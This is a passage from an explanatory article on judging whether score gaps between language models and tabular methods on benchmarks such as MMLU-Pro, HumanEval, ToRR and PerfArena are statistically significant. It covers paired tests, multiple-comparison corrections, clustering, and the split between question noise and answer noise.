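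A reader who picks any two of the ten models is choosing among 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.14. *Resolution Diagnostics* notes that the four unresolved pairs stay unresolved under this correction. The correction also leaves a fifth pair unresolved, ranks 5 and 6, which would then need about 12,400 questions.

The last column of the table treats the 14 subjects as clusters. If one model's advantage is concentrated in a few subjects, questions from the same subject provide overlapping evidence, so the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. Here *m* is the average number of questions per subject, about 859, and ICC is the correlation between the paired differences of two questions on the same subject. For ranks 4 and 5 this correlation is only 0.036, but the factor is 31.5. The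 largest gap in the table is then unresolved, although its p-value would still be about 0.009. In all, six of the nine pairs are unresolved.

This correction estimates how the gap might change on a new set of subjects. For readers who care only about these 14 subjects, the uncorrected column is the better guide, because they can treat the subjects as fixed. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on the choice of clusters. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty leaves all nine unresolved. The difficulty groups are hard to justify as clusters, since they come from the same ten models' scores.

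A smaller experiment in May 2026 tested four newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions each. Dropping every question on which any model's run produced an error left 1,350. Two of the three gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking stood out from noise, but the 2.8-point gap between Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not.

### Why one error bar per model cannot serve every comparison

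Leaderboards often print one margin of error next to each score, but the MMLU-Pro counts show why that isn't enough to judge the gap between two models. When the gap is small, its standard error is roughly √d/n, where d is the number of questions that exactly one of the two models got right and n is the total number of questions. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the sign test and the bootstrap both lead to this formula when there are many pass/fail questions.

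The fourth-ranked model, calme-2.4-rys-78b, disagrees with the third-ranked model on only 52 of the 12,032 questions, so the standard error of their gap is 0.06 points. It disagrees with the fifth-ranked model on 2,947 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.45 points. The smallest gap that can be resolved is about 0.17 points for the first pair and 1.3 points for the second, so no single error bar for calme-2.4-rys-78b can be right for both comparisons.

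Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. The seventh-ranked model scores 61.45% and the eighth 60.54%, each with a 95% margin of about 0.87 points, so about half of each interval overlaps the other. But the seventh-ranked model wins 352 of the 594 questions on which the two differ, and a sign test gives a p-value below 0.00001.

Wang's general argument uses a baseline model A and two models, B and B′, that are similar to each other but differ greatly from A. The difference between B and B′ has a much smaller variance than the difference between A and B. A leaderboard does not show this gap in variance if it computes each model's margin against a fixed reference or from an average over all opponents.

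Even so, a single error level is often a decent approximation. Wang measured paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a gap is about the same as that of one model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the model's accuracy and *N* is the number of questions. If the models' scores were independent, it would be √2 times as large.

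A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose two models both have probability *u* of answering a given question correctly, and answer independently. The difference between their scores on that question then has variance 2*u*(1 − *u*). If *u* varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, the average of 2*u*(1 − *u*) equals *p*(1 − *p*). Under this distribution, *u* is near 0 or 1 for most questions, so the models nearly always get them right or nearly always get them wrong.

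Wang's rule works for four of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs, where the standard errors are between 0.41 and 0.47 points and the rule gives between 0.42 and 0.45. For the other five, the standard errors are between 0.06 and 0.32. The models in each of those five pairs give very similar answers, and judging by their names, several pairs seem to be variants of one model. The rule suits unrelated models but is much too cautious for variants of the same model, which most architecture papers compare.

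### Question noise and answer noise

Wang splits the variance of a paired difference into question noise (from the choice of questions) and answer noise (from randomness in each model's answers), as in the earlier formula for repeated runs. Separating the two requires repeated answers to the same questions, and averaging over those answers reduces only the answer noise.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much pairing and averaging can help when comparing two models that each solve about half of the problems.

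| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang points out that Meta's Llama 3 report gives unpaired margins of around 7 points on this benchmark, so many of the differences in the report's table are smaller than the roughly 10 points needed to stand out from noise in an unpaired comparison.

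In most of Wang's measurements, answer noise was larger than question noise once the scores were paired. On 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from answer noise. Pairing removes much of the variation due to question difficulty, because models of similar ability tend to do worse on the same questions. Repeated answers therefore help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's score.

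In one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, both runs started from the same model, and the second method appeared better throughout training. With one answer per task, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. When Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors.

Which of the two kinds of noise is larger depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger than question noise when models sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes their answers fairly random, but smaller at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, so a researcher can't tell from the total in one table whether repeated answers would help.

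Averaging over many answers per question can also separate models whose difference disappears in use, so the practical margin still matters. If model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly on any attempt and model B has a 61% chance, the difference becomes statistically significant with enough answers per question. But if each model submits its most common answer from many attempts, both score about 100%.

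Neither kind of noise includes the randomness of training. Wang ran significance tests on pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of the pairs would be significant at the 0.05 level. The share was higher on one question-answering benchmark and lower on HellaSwag. A significant gap between two trained models may therefore reflect a lucky seed, and testing on more questions would not reveal this.

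Wang's measurements cover only benchmarks that score answers as correct or incorrect, and they ignore clusters such as the subjects in MMLU-Pro.

### Twenty-seven methods on 142 datasets

*Beyond IID* has a more typical architecture table, with datasets as the unit of replication. It compares 11 models for predicting one column of a table from the others. Three are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and take a new dataset's training rows as input, with no further training. The other eight, which include tree-based methods and neural networks, are each tested with default settings, with tuned settings, and as an ensemble of tuned versions. That makes 27 methods and 351 pairs.

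On each dataset, the researchers rescaled the errors so that the best of the 27 methods scored 0 and the worst 1. They ran a Wilcoxon test on every pair of methods and applied Holm's correction. Of the 351 pairs, 260 (74.1%) differed significantly, though the paper prints 74.6%. They then repeated the analysis on subsets of the datasets.

| Datasets | Number | Significant pairs out of 351 |
|---|---|---|
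| All | 142 | 260 |
| Random split into training and test rows | 103 | 265 |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | 163 |
| More than 100,000 training rows | 22 | 196 |
| Test rows later in time than training rows | 21 | 154 |
| Test rows from groups not seen in training | 18 | 18 |

The number of datasets only partly explains how many pairs of models differ significantly. More pairs do so on the 22 largest datasets than on the 52 smallest, presumably because scores on small datasets are noisier. Slightly more pairs differ significantly on the 103 datasets with random splits than on all 142. Foundation models lead on random splits and tuned neural networks lead elsewhere, so combining the two kinds of data partly cancels some differences. Only 5% of pairs differ significantly in the last row, whose 18 datasets include tasks such as predicting outcomes for a new hospital or country. Anyone with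 a similar task would learn little from the ranking below first place.

Many of the 351 comparisons are easy, such as a linear model with default settings against an ensemble of neural networks, so the 74% doesn't mean that the leading methods are well separated. Near the top, the order depends on the measure. An ensemble of tuned RealMLP networks has the best average rank, 7.2, ahead of the foundation model TabPFN-2.6 at 8.9. But TabPFN-2.6 has the smaller average shortfall from the best method on each dataset, 9.6% against 10.3%.

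Some significant differences are very small. Ensembling tuned versions of CatBoost, a tree-based method, lowers its average rescaled error from 0.174 to 0.167. The adjusted p-value is below 0.001 because the gain is consistent across datasets. Ensembling also increases prediction time from 0.20 to 1.10 seconds per thousand rows, so some users would reasonably skip it.

Two features of the analysis slightly weaken the pairwise tests. First, scores are rescaled by the worst method, so adding a very poor method would shrink the differences on some datasets more than on others. That could change the order of the differences by size, and so change the Wilcoxon p-value of a pair that doesn't include the new method. Second, the researchers did not run two of the foundation models on the 22 largest datasets and used the scores of a default random forest instead, so about 15% of the evidence on those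 two models comes from a different method.

The researchers also count how often each model is significantly best on a single dataset. For most datasets, these tests use overlapping scores from repeated cross-validation, which Zeng and colleagues found produce many false positives. This count is therefore less reliable than the 351-pair analysis, where each dataset contributes one score.

### When every pair is significant

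*The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on ten datasets of questions and writing tasks about tables. When the results were pooled over the datasets, all 91 pairs of models differed significantly, but nearly all the standardised differences (paired Cohen's *d*) were below 0.5. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that the large sample size may explain the contrast.

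For most datasets, each model has 3,500 observations, but they come from only 100 questions. Each question's table appears in 35 formats, which combine seven ways of writing a table as text with changes such as shuffled rows. A standardised difference of about 0.03 would be significant if the 3,500 observations were independent, but it would have to be about 0.20 with only 100 independent observations. The actual threshold lies between the two and depends on how far a model's lead on a question persists across formats.

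Ashury-Tahan and colleagues combine the ten p-values for each pair of models by taking their harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of 1/*p*. One dataset with p = 0.001 and nine with p = 1 would give a pooled value of about 0.01. A significant pooled result therefore shows that the two models differ on at least one dataset, but not which is better overall.

The top three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all have an average score of 0.50, yet the pooled test finds significant differences between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 0.08 on labelling table columns and trails it by 0.06 on summarising tables. The models probably differ, but the test gives no reason to rank one above another.

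A third measure, whether the two models' bootstrap intervals overlapped, gave a less extreme result. The intervals did not overlap for 79% of the pairs, and on single datasets for as few as 38%.

Model rankings based on only one table format changed considerably with the choice of format, and using several formats made them more stable. Fifty questions in two formats gave about as stable a ranking as 100 questions in one. This is a good reason to use many formats, as long as the sample size for p-values is still the number of questions.

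### Few problems and many pairs

Some benchmarks have thousands of measurements but few independent problems. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the running time, peak memory and energy use of the programs the models wrote. It measures 9,455 correct programs in seven programming languages and compares two programs only if they solve the same problem in the same language. One problem set has ten demanding programs from an established speed contest, and the other has 99 exercises from the coding site LeetCode.

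GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model beat significantly on any of the three measures. The other models' correct programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the LeetCode problems and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the ten demanding ones. Having no significant losses is a weaker result than beating every other model, because there may be too little data to detect a loss.

Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.0006 for each pair. On the ten-problem set, a model that was faster than the other on every problem would have an exact sign-test p-value of 0.002, so a sign test that counted each problem once could not separate any pair. On the 99 LeetCode problems, a model would need to be faster on at least 67. Counting the seven languages as separate evidence would make these thresholds easier to reach, but a model that chooses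 a slow algorithm in Java may well choose it in C++ too. Any bootstrap should therefore resample whole problems, with all their languages.

The LeetCode ratios also depend on how Rua and colleagues chose the problems. From 1,973 candidates, they kept the 33 at each of three difficulty levels with the largest relative difference between slow and fast human submissions. This selection makes differences between models easier to detect, but the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary exercises. On the LeetCode problems, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest programs in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest in the other five languages.

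How many gaps stand out from noise depends as much on the metric as on the number of problems. *CADEngBench*, for instance, separated 18 of its 28 model pairs on one metric and none on another.

### How often papers report a test

Most benchmark papers don't report any of these counts. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16% of them, about 71, used statistical testing.

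Lewis's study of coding agents is one of the more complete recent examples. It reports bootstrap intervals, counts of wins, losses and ties, and exact sign tests, but its pooled task counts don't show how many repositories the wins came from.

*Resolution Diagnostics* recommends that leaderboards publish the number of shared questions, the smallest gap the benchmark can detect, the correction for multiple comparisons and every model's result on every question. Wang also asks benchmark builders to release question-level results, ideally with several answers per question. For pass/fail questions, a reader comparing two models needs only three numbers from those files to calculate the gap, its standard error and the exact p-value. These are the total number of questions and, for each model, the number it answered correctly and the other did not. For the seventh- and eighth-ranked models on MMLU-Pro,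 they are 12,032, 352 and 242.
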